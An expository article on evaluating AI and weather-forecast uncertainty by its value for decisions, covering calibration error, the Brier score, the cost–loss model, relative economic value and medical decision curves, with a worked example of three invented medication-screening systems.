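# Judging AI uncertainty by its value for decisions

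## Forecasts, confidence and the decisions they serve

AI systems often attach a measure of uncertainty to their outputs. An image classifier gives a probability along with its label, and a language model may write that it is 80% sure of an answer. Researchers mostly judge these figures by their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a calibrated system gives many events a 70% chance each, about 70% of them happen. Weather forecasters, who call this property reliability, have checked it for much longer. The US National Weather Service has published rain probabilities across the country since 1965, and meteorologists had noticed well before then that good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. So they also check whether forecasts distinguish rainy days from dry ones, and whether people make better decisions with them than without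 them.

### The forms an AI system's uncertainty takes

The simplest case is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. For each input, it computes a raw score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence in the prediction. With two classes, such as harmful and harmless, the output is a forecast in the meteorologist's sense, a probability that a particular event will happen.

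When asked how sure it is, a language model can also reply with a number or a phrase like "fairly confident". It generates this reply in the same way as the rest of its answer, and the number may not match the probabilities the model computes internally when it picks its words.

Some systems abstain by declining to answer or passing the case to someone else. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of a diagnostic network that hands a patient over to a doctor when its confidence is low. An abstention carries less information than a probability, because the user learns only that the confidence fell below some threshold. Whoever set that threshold has already made part of the user's decision.

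### Calibration and discrimination

For a system that predicts labels, Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. No finite test can check this at every value of p, so evaluators sort the predictions into M groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compare averages within each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo and colleagues took from a 2015 paper by Naeini and others, is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

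$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of predictions, |B_m| is the number in bin m, acc is the share of those that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. For forecasts of an event, the event's observed frequency replaces acc and the average stated probability replaces conf.

An ECE of 0.05 means that stated probabilities differ from observed frequencies by five percentage points on average. Because the ECE weights each bin by its share of cases, a large error in a small bin barely changes it, which matters for safety. Suppose a system gives a 10% chance of disaster to one case in a hundred, and disaster follows in 60% of those cases. That error of fifty points adds only 0.005 to the ECE. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any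 bin, regardless of the bin's size.

A forecaster can reach an ECE of zero without knowing anything about individual cases, by stating the base rate every time. The base rate is how often the event happens overall (meteorologists call it climatology). This forecaster lacks discrimination. A score discriminates well if it is usually higher for cases where the event happens than for cases where it does not, whatever scale it uses.

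*What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, an essay from the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, illustrates the difference with an image classifier that is right on half of its images. Several models could supply the classifier's confidence, and it could then abstain on the images where that confidence is lower.

| Confidence on each half of the images | Accuracy on each half | Calibrated? | Accuracy on the images it still answers |
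|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% and 50% | Yes | 50%, since all images tie |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 60% and 40% | Yes | 60% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 80% and 20% | Yes | 80% |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 80% and 20% | No | 80% |

Three of these models have an ECE of zero, but they differ widely in how much they gain from abstaining. The overconfident model listed last does as well as the best of those three because it gives the same images its highest confidence. However, finding the right cut-off for it requires a set of cases with known answers.

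### How meteorologists came to score forecasts

Arguments about how to score forecasts are nearly as old as public forecasting. In the early 1860s people questioned the accuracy of the storm warnings that Britain's Meteorological Department issued under Admiral Fitzroy. In 1884 Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published results from an experimental tornado forecasting program. The meteorologist Allan Murphy recounts that Finley's scoring method counted more than 95% of the forecasts as correct, and that critics soon objected. Tornadoes are rare, so a person who never predicted one would also have been right nearly every time.

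The score that most fields now use for probabilities came from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, started from a practical nuisance: forecasters who knew how their employer would score them could "play the system" and announce something other than what they believed. Brier wanted a score that gave them no reason to. In its modern form for a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability f and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

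$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. To see why hedging does not pay, take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is p and announces f. By the forecaster's own lights the expected score is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term does not depend on the announcement, and the squared term is smallest when f equals p. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true belief.

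Brier's original formula added up the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2, twice the modern range. Ten actual forecasts in the paper scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who couldn't tell which ones would be wet would have done best by announcing 30% each time, for a score of 0.42. Announcing 20% each time would have scored 0.44. A forecaster therefore gets some credit for matching the overall frequency of rain and a good deal more for recognising when it will rain. Meteorologists later split the score into separate parts for these two skills, called reliability and resolution.

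In the same short paper, Brier warned that a close match between stated and observed probabilities is "not sufficient to indicate how useful the forecasts are". One also needs to know how often the forecaster uses each probability, and the most useful forecasts generally lie near 0 or 1. The match still mattered to Brier. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, rain followed only half of those at 80% or above, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale. This is now called recalibration, which means changing stated probabilities to fit the frequencies observed in cases with known outcomes.

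### When a precaution is worth its cost

Brier's paper left open how to measure usefulness. J. C. Thompson, another American meteorologist, approached that question from the perspective of people who act on forecasts, first in a 1952 paper on the shortcomings of categorical (yes-or-no) forecasts and then in a 1955 paper with Brier. This work used the cost–loss model, which Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces back to work by Ångström in 1922.

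In the model, a person faces a possible harmful event and can take a precaution against it. The precaution costs C whether or not the event occurs. If the event occurs and the person has not taken the precaution, they lose L.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | C | C |
| Do nothing | L | 0 |

Consider all the occasions on which the event has probability p. Taking the precaution costs C every time. Doing nothing costs L on a fraction p of the occasions and nothing on the rest, so its average cost is pL. The precaution is the cheaper course whenever pL is greater than C, and dividing by L gives the rule:

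$$\text{protect when } p > \alpha, \qquad \alpha = \frac{C}{L}.$$

At p = α the two courses cost the same. The user's cost–loss ratio, α, is the only thing about the user that affects the decision. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* gives an example in which the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, so the user should act once the probability exceeds 10%.

In this derivation, p is the actual frequency of harm. If a system forecasts a 10% chance of harm when the true rate is 20%, a user with an α of 0.15 who trusts the forecast will skip a precaution that would have been worth taking. Richardson therefore gives α as the best threshold only for reliable forecasts, and recommends correcting unreliable ones before users see them.

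When the stakes are high and the precaution is cheap, α is small. Suppose that checking a prescription takes 5 dollars' worth of a pharmacist's time and that an undetected harmful prescription costs 500 dollars on average. Then α is 0.01, and the pharmacist could make a hundred checks for every harmful prescription found and break even. With a loss of 5,000 dollars, the pharmacist could make a thousand. If a system assigns a 95% probability that a prescription is safe, the pharmacist has a strong reason to check it, because the remaining 5% is five times the 1% threshold for a 500-dollar loss.

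Low ratios seem to be common outside medicine too. The few studies that Richardson lists put α at 0.03 for raisin growers protecting drying fruit from rain, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for airlines deciding how much fuel to load, and 0.125 for crews gritting roads in winter. All of these users would want to act before the chance of bad weather reached 50%.

A categorical forecast imposes a single decision threshold on everyone who uses it. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, assumes that a forecaster who must choose between "rain" and "no rain" will name the likelier outcome, which in effect sets α at 0.5 for the whole community. A raisin grower who needs to act once the chance of rain reaches 3% then gets no warning until it passes 50%. An AI system that flags a case only when it estimates that harm is more likely than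 not would impose the same threshold on its users.

Thompson (1972), in *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting*, combined forecast records with a survey of weather losses in American farming and industry. Timely warnings could have averted losses of about 5.3 billion dollars a year, before counting the cost of the precautions. Thompson put the possible savings at 739 million dollars, of which 417 million would have required more accurate forecasts. The other 322 million, or 44%, would have come from telling users how uncertain the existing forecasts were and letting each user decide accordingly. Many of the survey answers were guesses, so the split is rough.

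In a smaller case of Carter's, the gain was more modest. For aircraft landing and taking off in Seattle over one autumn and winter, weather expenses were 10.9% of the protectable losses when decisions were based on categorical forecasts of cloud height, and 10.3% when they were based on probabilities. Perfect forecasts would have reduced expenses to 7.8%, so the probabilities closed about a fifth of the gap. The gain evidently depends on the forecasts and the user, which is a reason to compute it for each case.

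Richardson names two simplifications in the model. It assumes that the user can put a number on every consequence and cares only about average expense over the long run. A small firm that could go bankrupt after one bad season has good reason to protect itself at probabilities below α, and both Thompson and Carter work out a more cautious strategy for such users. The simple table also assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss.

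The rule needs only the ratio of cost to loss, which people can often supply even when a loss, such as an injury, is hard to price. Richardson (2022), in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, observes that users without explicit costs and losses still know how much false alarms matter to them compared with missed events. A pharmacist who would accept up to 50 checks for each harmful order found has an α of 0.02, whatever the dollar value of an injury.

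### Three ways for a forecast to be good

By the 1990s meteorologists had many ways to score forecasts but no agreement about what made a forecast good. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three meanings of "good". Consistency is the agreement between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgment. Quality is the agreement between forecasts and what happened. Value is the benefit, economic or otherwise, that decision makers get from using the forecasts.

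A forecast can do well on consistency, quality or value and badly on another of the three. A forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of rain but announces 60%, to avoid complaints from people who get wet, is inconsistent, and the inflated number will also reduce the forecast's quality and value. Murphy regarded the common practice of leaving out uncertainty altogether as "an extreme form of inconsistency", in a passage that Brown quotes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*. Murphy also reported that value does not rise in proportion to quality. When quality is measured by a single number, value "may not be monotonic" in it, so a forecasting system could improve its score on that measure and become less valuable to some of its users.

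Consistency is the hardest of the three for an outsider to check. Brooks and Doswell (1996) say that it is the only one wholly under the forecaster's control, and that they could not assess it because they had no access to the forecasters' judgments. Checking the consistency of a language model's stated confidence is just as hard and perhaps harder, since it is not obvious what would count as the model's own judgment. An evaluator can assess quality and value with only a record of forecasts, outcomes and decisions, which can be collected for an AI system much as for a weather service.

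In Murphy's scheme calibration is one aspect of quality, and discrimination is another. ECE measures only calibration.

### How calibration became the standard in deep learning

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues repeated the test in 2017 on the much larger networks of the day and found that these networks were typically poorly calibrated. They compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network from 2016 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in a hundred classes. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the newer network was more accurate but had an average confidence well above its accuracy.

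ECE rose as Guo and colleagues made networks deeper or wider, and fell as they strengthened weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small. They offered an explanation but did not claim to have shown causes. Training minimises negative log-likelihood, which is large when a network gives the correct class a low probability. Once a big network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce this quantity further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the network's probabilities for new images got worse by this measure while its error rate on them fell from 29% to 27%.

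They also offered a simple remedy, temperature scaling, which rescales all of a network's raw scores by a single number chosen to fit held-out examples. This changes the network's confidence but not its predicted labels. It was surprisingly effective on most of their datasets.

The combination of a striking problem, a one-number measure of it and a simple fix attracted other researchers. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) credited ECE with a surge of work on calibrated networks, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) named the study by Guo and colleagues as the most notable in the field. By the 2020s calibration had become a routine benchmark, and OpenAI included it in the GPT-4 technical report.

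The ICLR Blogposts essay argues that research on calibration came to neglect discrimination, the ability to separate outputs that are likely to be wrong from those that are likely to be right. Guo and colleagues motivated calibration with a self-driving car that should rely on other sensors when its camera network is unsure, and with a diagnostic network that should defer to a doctor. Both examples require discrimination, because the system must recognise which of its own outputs are likely to be wrong. The essay plausibly explains why few people noticed the neglect. In earlier two-class work, researchers routinely measured discrimination and added calibration to it. Guo and colleagues worked with many classes and forecast whether each prediction was correct. The usual performance measure was now label accuracy, which does not show whether confidence separates right labels from wrong ones.

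The word "overconfident" probably added to the confusion. It ordinarily describes someone who misjudges a particular situation, but the calibration literature uses it to describe an average over many cases. A network can be overconfident on average and still give every wrong answer lower confidence than every correct one.

### A thousand medication orders

In an invented example, a hospital tests three software systems that screen medication orders for harmful mistakes. Each system screens the same 1,000 orders, of which 100 are harmful. The precaution is a pharmacist's check, which costs C per order. The example assumes that a check always catches a harmful order and that an unchecked harmful order costs L.

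System A gives every order a 10% probability of harm. System B sorts the orders into a large group at 1% and a smaller one at 60%. System C puts most orders at 5% and a few at 88.3%.

| System | Stated probability of harm | Orders | Harmful orders | Observed frequency | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| B | 1% | 800 | 20 | 2.5% | 1.5 |
| B | 60% | 200 | 80 | 40% | 20 |
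| C | 5% | 940 | 47 | 5% | 0 |
| C | 88.3% | 60 | 53 | 88.3% | 0 |

Systems A and C have an ECE of 0, apart from rounding in C's upper group. For System B, weighting each gap by its share of the orders gives

$$\text{ECE}_B = \frac{800}{1000}\times 0.015 + \frac{200}{1000}\times 0.20 = 0.012 + 0.040 = 0.052.$$

For orders given System B's low figure, harm is two and a half times as frequent as stated. Its high figure is too high by half and accounts for most of the ECE, although the low figure covers four times as many orders.

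A hospital that chose on ECE alone would reject System B and have no basis for choosing between Systems A and C. With System A, the cost–loss rule gives all 1,000 orders the same answer, which is to check them all if α is below 0.1 and none if it is above. Systems B and C let the pharmacist treat some orders differently from others. System B's low group contains 20 harmful orders, and System C's contains 47. Which system the hospital should install depends on the cost of a check (C) relative to the loss from a missed mistake (L), and the formula for ECE includes neither.

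## How to compute what the uncertainty is worth to each user

A hospital that has put a figure on its cost–loss ratio, α, can work out what each screening system would have cost it on past orders. Two other expenses give that figure a scale. One is what the hospital would have paid if it had known only the base rate, and the other is what it would have paid if it had known in advance which orders were harmful. Relative economic value, V, combines the three:

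$$V = \frac{E_{\text{base}} - E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{base}} - E_{\text{perfect}}}$$

V is the share of a perfect forecast's savings that the user gets from the actual forecasts. At V = 1, the forecasts are as useful to that user as perfect ones. At V = 0, the user would have done equally well with the base rate alone, and below 0, the user would have done better to ignore the forecasts.

### Setting the cost–loss ratio

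The evaluator first lists what the user can do. A pharmacist either checks an order or lets it through, which fits the two rows of the cost–loss table. Setting α takes more thought, because people rarely agree on the size of a loss. Choosing a range and being ready to defend both ends is safer than picking one figure.

The value of α depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose that a check costs the hospital 5 dollars and that a missed harmful order costs it 100 dollars in extra treatment. If we count only the hospital's losses, α is 0.05. If the missed order also costs the patient 150 dollars in lost wages, the total loss is 250 dollars and α falls to 0.02. Leaving out someone who bears part of the loss raises α and makes the precaution look less worthwhile than it is.

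When a loss has no obvious price, Richardson describes how to find the threshold from the user's preferences. The user names the best and worst outcomes, which here are an unchecked order that turns out to be harmless and one that turns out to be harmful. The evaluator then offers a choice between the certain expense of a check and a gamble that ends in the worst outcome with probability p and in the best outcome otherwise. The user's threshold is the p at which both options seem equally good. People who dislike risk will settle on a lower p than the costs alone imply, and Richardson thinks this probably describes most users.

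Doctors may find it easier to say how many needless interventions they would accept for each useful one than to name a threshold. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2026) converts nine false positives per true positive to a threshold of 0.1.

The threshold can also differ from patient to patient. In Millard and colleagues' prostate cancer screening example, younger patients stand to gain more years from early detection and have a lower risk of complications, so a lower threshold suits them. When such differences are large, the evaluator should compute V separately for each patient group.

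### Comparing the three expenses

The calculation needs a log of the probabilities the system stated and what happened in each case, including the cases in which nobody took the precaution. Weather services can observe every outcome, since rain falls whether or not anyone prepared for it, but a hospital may miss some. If pharmacists look only at the orders the software flags, mistakes in the other orders can go unrecorded, and the software will seem more valuable than it is. During a trial, pharmacists therefore need to check every order, or at least a random sample of the unflagged ones.

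The evaluator then applies the cost–loss rule to each logged case, as if the user had checked every order whose stated probability of harm exceeded α. It is convenient to measure expenses in units of L, so that a check costs α and a missed harmful order costs 1. With o for the base rate, the average expenses per order are

$$E_{\text{forecast}} = \alpha \times (\text{share checked}) + (\text{share harmful and unchecked}),$$

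$$E_{\text{base}} = \min(\alpha, o), \qquad E_{\text{perfect}} = \alpha o.$$

Someone who knows only the base rate can check every order, at an expense of α per order, or check none, at an expense of o per order, and will choose the option with the lower expense. Someone with perfect knowledge checks only the harmful orders.

System B gives 800 orders a 1% probability of harm and 200 orders a 60% probability. Any user with an α between 1% and 60% checks the same 200 orders and misses the 20 harmful ones among the other 800. The value of System B's probabilities still depends heavily on the user. The expenses in the table are for all 1,000 orders, in units of L.

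| α | Base rate alone | Following System B | Perfect forecast | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20 (check all) | 4 + 20 = 24 | 2 | −0.22 |
| 0.05 | 50 (check all) | 10 + 20 = 30 | 5 | 0.44 |
| 0.10 | 100 (all or none) | 20 + 20 = 40 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 100 (check none) | 100 + 20 = 120 | 50 | −0.40 |

System A's uncertainty is worth 0 to every user, because each one checks everything or nothing, as they would if they knew only the base rate.

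The user with an α of 0.02 is the most cautious of the four in the table, and System B makes that user worse off. This user considers a missed harmful order fifty times as bad as a check and would have checked all 1,000 orders without the software. The user skipped 800 of those checks because System B gave each of those orders a 1% chance of being harmful, but 2.5% of them were harmful. The user with an α of 0.50 instead loses by making 200 checks that they would have skipped if they had known only the base rate.

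The hospital pays $1,000 for its 200 checks and $2,000 for treating the 20 missed cases. Checking every order would have cost $5,000, so the hospital itself saves $2,000. The patients in those 20 cases lose $3,000 in wages. When the evaluator counts everyone's losses, System B costs $1,000 more than checking everything. The hospital's accountant, using an α of 0.05, would report a V of 0.44, while an evaluator who included the patients would report −0.22 for the same software and orders.

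An estimate of V also carries sampling error. At an α of 0.02, System B would break even if 16 of the 800 low-probability orders were harmful, and 20 were. Chance could easily account for a difference of four, so the negative value at 0.02 suggests harm but doesn't prove it. Evaluators commonly show this uncertainty with the bootstrap, which means drawing many new samples of 1,000 orders from the log, with repetition allowed, and computing V for each. If the results at 0.02 fall on both sides of zero, the hospital needs more data before it can say whether System B helps or harms its most cautious users.

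### Reading the value curve

Repeating the calculation for every α gives a value curve. System B's curve is 0 up to an α of 0.01, because users with an α this low check every order anyway. Just above 0.01, it drops to about −1.3. It then rises, crossing zero at 0.025 and peaking at 0.67 when α is 0.10. It falls back to zero at 0.40, is negative between 0.40 and 0.60, and is 0 from 0.60 on, where users check nothing.

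The crossing points at 0.025 and 0.40 are the actual frequencies of harm in System B's two groups. Users between these points save money by checking one group and skipping the other. All other users should treat both groups alike, and they lose money whenever System B's stated probabilities lead them to treat the groups differently.

The peak has a simple formula. Let H be the hit rate, the share of harmful orders that the user checks, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless orders that the user checks. The expense of following the forecasts is then

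$$E_{\text{forecast}} = \alpha\,[Ho + F(1-o)] + (1-H)\,o.$$

When α equals the base rate o, the other two expenses are E_base = o and E_perfect = o². Substituting these gives

$$V = \frac{o(1-o)(H-F)}{o(1-o)} = H - F.$$

With System B, the pharmacist checks 80 of the 100 harmful orders and 120 of the 900 harmless ones. The hit rate is 0.80 and the false-alarm rate is 0.13. Their difference is the 0.67 in the table.

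The difference H − F measures how well a decision rule separates harmful from harmless cases, so discrimination determines how high the peak is. Forecasts help most at α = o, where checking everything and checking nothing have the same expected cost, so the base rate gives no reason to prefer either. As α moves towards 0 or 1, the expected cost of one of these fixed policies becomes very low, which makes it hard to improve on. A user with a very low α already does well by taking the precaution every time, and gains from a forecast only if its low probabilities are trustworthy enough to justify skipping some precautions.

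Richardson also concludes from the formula that no single score can measure what a whole range of users will gain, because away from the peak V depends on H and F separately as well as on their difference. In the hospital, for example, System C's V is 0 at an α of 0.02, 0.52 at 0.10 and 0.46 at 0.50. System B is better than System C at 0.10 but worse at the other two ratios.

### What users gained from the ECMWF ensemble

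Richardson worked out the method using real forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The centre runs its weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions, which is called ensemble forecasting. If rain falls in 15 of 50 runs, the ensemble's probability of rain is 30%. Richardson compared these probabilities with the yes-or-no forecast from a single run of the same model, called the control forecast.

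Richardson studied forecasts made five days ahead of whether more than a millimetre of rain would fall in a day, covering the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. Users with an α of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts from the control forecast, while those with an α below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. The probabilities were worth more than the control forecast to every user, and useful to a much wider range of users.

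This is because a yes-or-no forecast uses a single threshold, which gives every user the same hit rate and false-alarm rate. With probabilities, each user can choose their own threshold and get a different pair of rates.

An earlier newsletter article, Richardson's *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. It covers ensemble forecasts made six days ahead for Europe in January and February 1998. For temperatures more than four degrees above normal, a user with an α of 0.1 received 40% of the perfect forecast's value by acting whenever the probability reached 10%. With the same forecasts, that user received no value by waiting until the probability passed 50%.

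Richardson (2000), in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, estimated that the ensemble's extra information benefited users as much as many years of work on the forecast model. For many users, the ensemble's probabilities were worth more than a single forecast made closer to the event.

Palmer and Richardson compared the ensemble with a stronger forecast than the control, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, for rain in Europe in the summer of 2014. The ensemble was more valuable at every cost–loss ratio, and the high-resolution forecast was again worthless to users with high or low ratios. They noted that the single forecast improves when a forecaster "dresses" it with a spread of outcomes derived from its past errors, although the ensemble remains better. Some of the ensemble's advantage therefore comes from stating any uncertainty at all, and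 the rest presumably comes from showing which days are harder to predict. In Richardson's results for seven-day forecasts in the winter of 2021–22, the ensemble was still useful to a wider range of users than a single run.

The number of runs matters most to cautious users. In an idealised study of perfectly reliable ensembles, Richardson found that going from 10 runs to 50 helped all users. For an event with a base rate of 5%, adding more runs mainly helped users with a low α. For an event with a base rate of 1%, and users concentrated at a low α, several hundred runs brought benefits. This is partly because ten runs cannot produce a probability between 0 and 10%, so a user with an α of 0.03 cannot use them to distinguish a 1% risk from a 6% risk. The same limit would apply if an evaluator measured a language model's confidence by asking it a question ten times and counting how often the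 answers agreed.

### The best threshold in hindsight

Richardson's curves for the ensemble show the forecasts' potential value, which is what each user would have gained with the best threshold for them. The evaluator picks that threshold after seeing the outcomes, but users have to decide before then. If they take the stated probabilities at face value, they act when the probability exceeds α, and they may gain less. For calibrated forecasts, the two gains are the same apart from sampling error.

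The two values differ for System B. At an α of 0.02, the best threshold in hindsight is anything below 1%. The pharmacist then checks every order, so the potential value is 0, compared with −0.22 at face value. At an α of 0.50, the best threshold is above 60%, so the pharmacist checks nothing and the potential value is again 0, compared with −0.40 at face value.

In general, potential value cannot fall below 0 as long as the available thresholds include "always act" and "never act", so a curve of potential value cannot show that a system will harm people who believe its probabilities. It can only show that the system contains useful information. Anyone reading a published value curve for safety purposes needs to find out whether it plots potential value or the value to people who take the probabilities at face value.

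Several forecasting studies from 2026 show how practice varies:

- *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) reports the highest value over a range of thresholds and states clearly that a threshold fixed in advance might deliver less.
- *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which covers rain forecasts up to six hours ahead, also tries every available threshold and reports the maximum.
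- *A plug-in energy-balance freezing module for transformer frost nowcasting without leaf-sensor inputs* (2026) recalibrates its frost probabilities on one set of data and then uses α itself as the threshold on another, for 25 ratios from 0.02 to 0.50.

The frost study's method suits a developer who plans to recalibrate a system before release, because the correction doesn't use the test outcomes. If users will see the raw probabilities, the evaluator should score those. Computing the potential value is also useful, because the gap between the two curves shows how much users lose by acting on the raw probabilities.

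### Value curves for AI weather models

Value curves have become a common test for weather models that learn from past data instead of solving the equations of physics. In an early example from Google DeepMind, *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) compared the GenCast model's ensemble with ECMWF's on forecasts of heat so extreme that a given place reaches it about once in seven years. For a user with an α of 0.05, GenCast's forecasts one day ahead had 1.9 times the relative economic value of ECMWF's. For tropical cyclones and an α of 0.01, GenCast's value was 11% higher one day ahead, 38% higher at three days and 106% higher at five.

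These percentages are ratios of one V to another, so they don't show how large either V is. A rise from 0.05 to 0.10 and a rise from 0.40 to 0.80 are both improvements of 100%, but the second is worth eight times as much to the user. Price and colleagues also plot the full curves, which are more informative than the headline percentages.

A better score does not always mean better decisions. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) found that FGN, GenCast's successor at DeepMind, beat GenCast on nearly all targets by the continuous ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule for quantities such as temperature, with an average improvement of 6.5%. FGN was also more valuable to users for extreme wind, but only as valuable as GenCast for extreme heat. Its cyclone forecasts were more valuable at almost every ratio where either model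 had any value, and the gains were largest at small ratios and longer lead times, which matter most to people preparing for a cyclone.

It is still hard to make forecasts useful to very cautious users, who have very low cost–loss ratios. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) uses each cost–loss ratio as the decision threshold and plots value for ratios down to about 0.001. The models tested provided little or no value at ratios below 0.01 for rain, wind speed and a standard measure of pressure in the middle atmosphere.

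A more detailed comparison starts from Aardvark Weather, an AI system that turns raw observations directly into a single forecast with no measure of uncertainty. Almeida, Otero and colleagues (*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, 2026) added random variation at two points in the system and trained it further so that it could produce an ensemble of 49 forecasts. They used the resulting probabilities without adjusting them. The comparison covered unusually high or low values of temperature, wind and pressure, each with a base rate of about 10%.

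| | Single forecast | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios with positive value, one day ahead | about 0.06 to 0.56 | 0.01 to 0.89 |
| Average peak value, ten days ahead | 0.07 | 0.32 |

The ensemble was thus useful to many cautious users for whom the single forecast was worthless. Some of the gain came from better accuracy rather than from the probabilities, because the extra training also made the average forecast about 11% more accurate. The new ensemble still scored considerably worse than ECMWF's on the continuous ranked probability score.

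Strong winds at weather stations one day ahead were one exception. The ensemble had a higher peak value than the single forecast, 0.34 against 0.23, but it had value only for ratios from 0.04 to 0.25, while the single forecast had value from 0.08 to 0.28. A wind-farm operator with an α of 0.27 would have gained a little from the single forecast and nothing from the ensemble. The study's main results compare the forecasts only at their peaks, so they don't show this operator's result.

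The weather on one day resembles the weather on the next, so Almeida and colleagues computed their error margins with a bootstrap that draws blocks of neighbouring dates instead of single dates. The same precaution makes sense for an AI system whose cases come in clusters, such as many orders from the same doctor or many questions from the same conversation.

Even a full set of value curves may not settle which model is best. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared a machine-learned ensemble with ECMWF's on three kinds of decision: protecting crops from frost, protecting people from heat and promising wind power to the grid. Some differences between the models appeared only when they looked at decisions, and the ranking could change even between tasks that seemed similar. Raeth and Ludwig made up plausible costs for these tasks because they could not find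 any published ones. That limits what we can conclude about actual farmers, but the study still shows that a ranking on one task is weak evidence about another.

### Net benefit and decision curves in medicine

Medical researchers use a close relative of the value curve. Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 for models that predict whether a patient has, or will develop, a disease. Its measure is net benefit. If TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and n the number of patients, then

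$$\text{NB} = \frac{\text{TP}}{n} - \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\text{FP}}{n}.$$

Net benefit weights false positives by the odds of the decision threshold. At a threshold of 0.10, the odds are 1 to 9, so nine needless interventions cancel one useful one. At that threshold, System B finds 80 harmful orders and prompts 120 needless checks per 1,000 orders, for a net benefit of 0.080 − 0.120/9 = 0.067. This is equivalent to finding 67 harmful orders per 1,000 with no needless checks, which is easier to explain to a doctor than a share of a perfect forecast's savings.

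Net benefit and expense contain the same information. A user pays α for each true or false positive and 1 for each miss, and the share of misses is o − TP/n. Adding these up gives

$$E_{\text{forecast}} = \alpha\,\frac{\text{TP}+\text{FP}}{n} + o - \frac{\text{TP}}{n} = o - (1-\alpha)\,\text{NB}.$$

For System B at 0.10, this is 0.10 − 0.9 × 0.067 = 0.04 per order, or 40 per thousand, as before.

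A decision curve plots a model's net benefit against the threshold, alongside lines for treating everyone and treating no one. The model is useful only at thresholds where its curve lies above both lines.

| α | System B | Check all | Check none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.078 | 0.082 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.074 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.067 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −0.040 | −0.800 | 0 |

At 0.02, System B has its highest net benefit in the table, 0.078, but it still does harm because checking every order gives 0.082. A paper that reports a positive net benefit without the line for treating everyone can therefore mislead readers, especially about cautious users. V avoids this problem because it already includes the comparison with the base rate.

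Some medical researchers divide net benefit by the base rate and call the result relative utility or standardised net benefit. For users whose α is at or above the base rate, this equals V. System B's net benefit of −0.040 at a threshold of 0.50 becomes −0.40. For more cautious users, V differs because it compares the system with treating everyone, which is their alternative.

Computer scientists developed a third display, the Brier curve, which plots the cost of a model's errors at each threshold. Millard and colleagues, who include one of its inventors, Peter Flach, worked out how it relates to the decision curve. If BC is the height of the Brier curve, then

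$$\text{NB} = o - \frac{\text{BC}}{2(1-\alpha)}.$$

The two curves therefore always favour the same model at any single threshold. In the cost–loss model, half of BC is the user's expense minus the expense with a perfect forecast. For System B at 0.10, that is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03.

Net benefit and the Brier curve stop agreeing when someone compares or adds up results from different thresholds. Net benefit counts each true positive as 1 at every threshold, which amounts to assuming that a missed case is equally bad for all users. The Brier curve instead holds the combined harm of a miss and a false alarm constant. Millard and colleagues examine several medical examples and find that each assumption holds only in special circumstances. Anyone averaging over users therefore has to decide how to weight them.

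They also recommend adding a curve that shows the highest net benefit any threshold on the model's scores could achieve. This is the medical version of potential value. In a simulation with 10,000 patients, 20% of whom had the disease, the model's actual net benefit was well below this maximum for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.6. Recalibrating the model could have made it substantially more useful at those thresholds without changing how it ranked patients.

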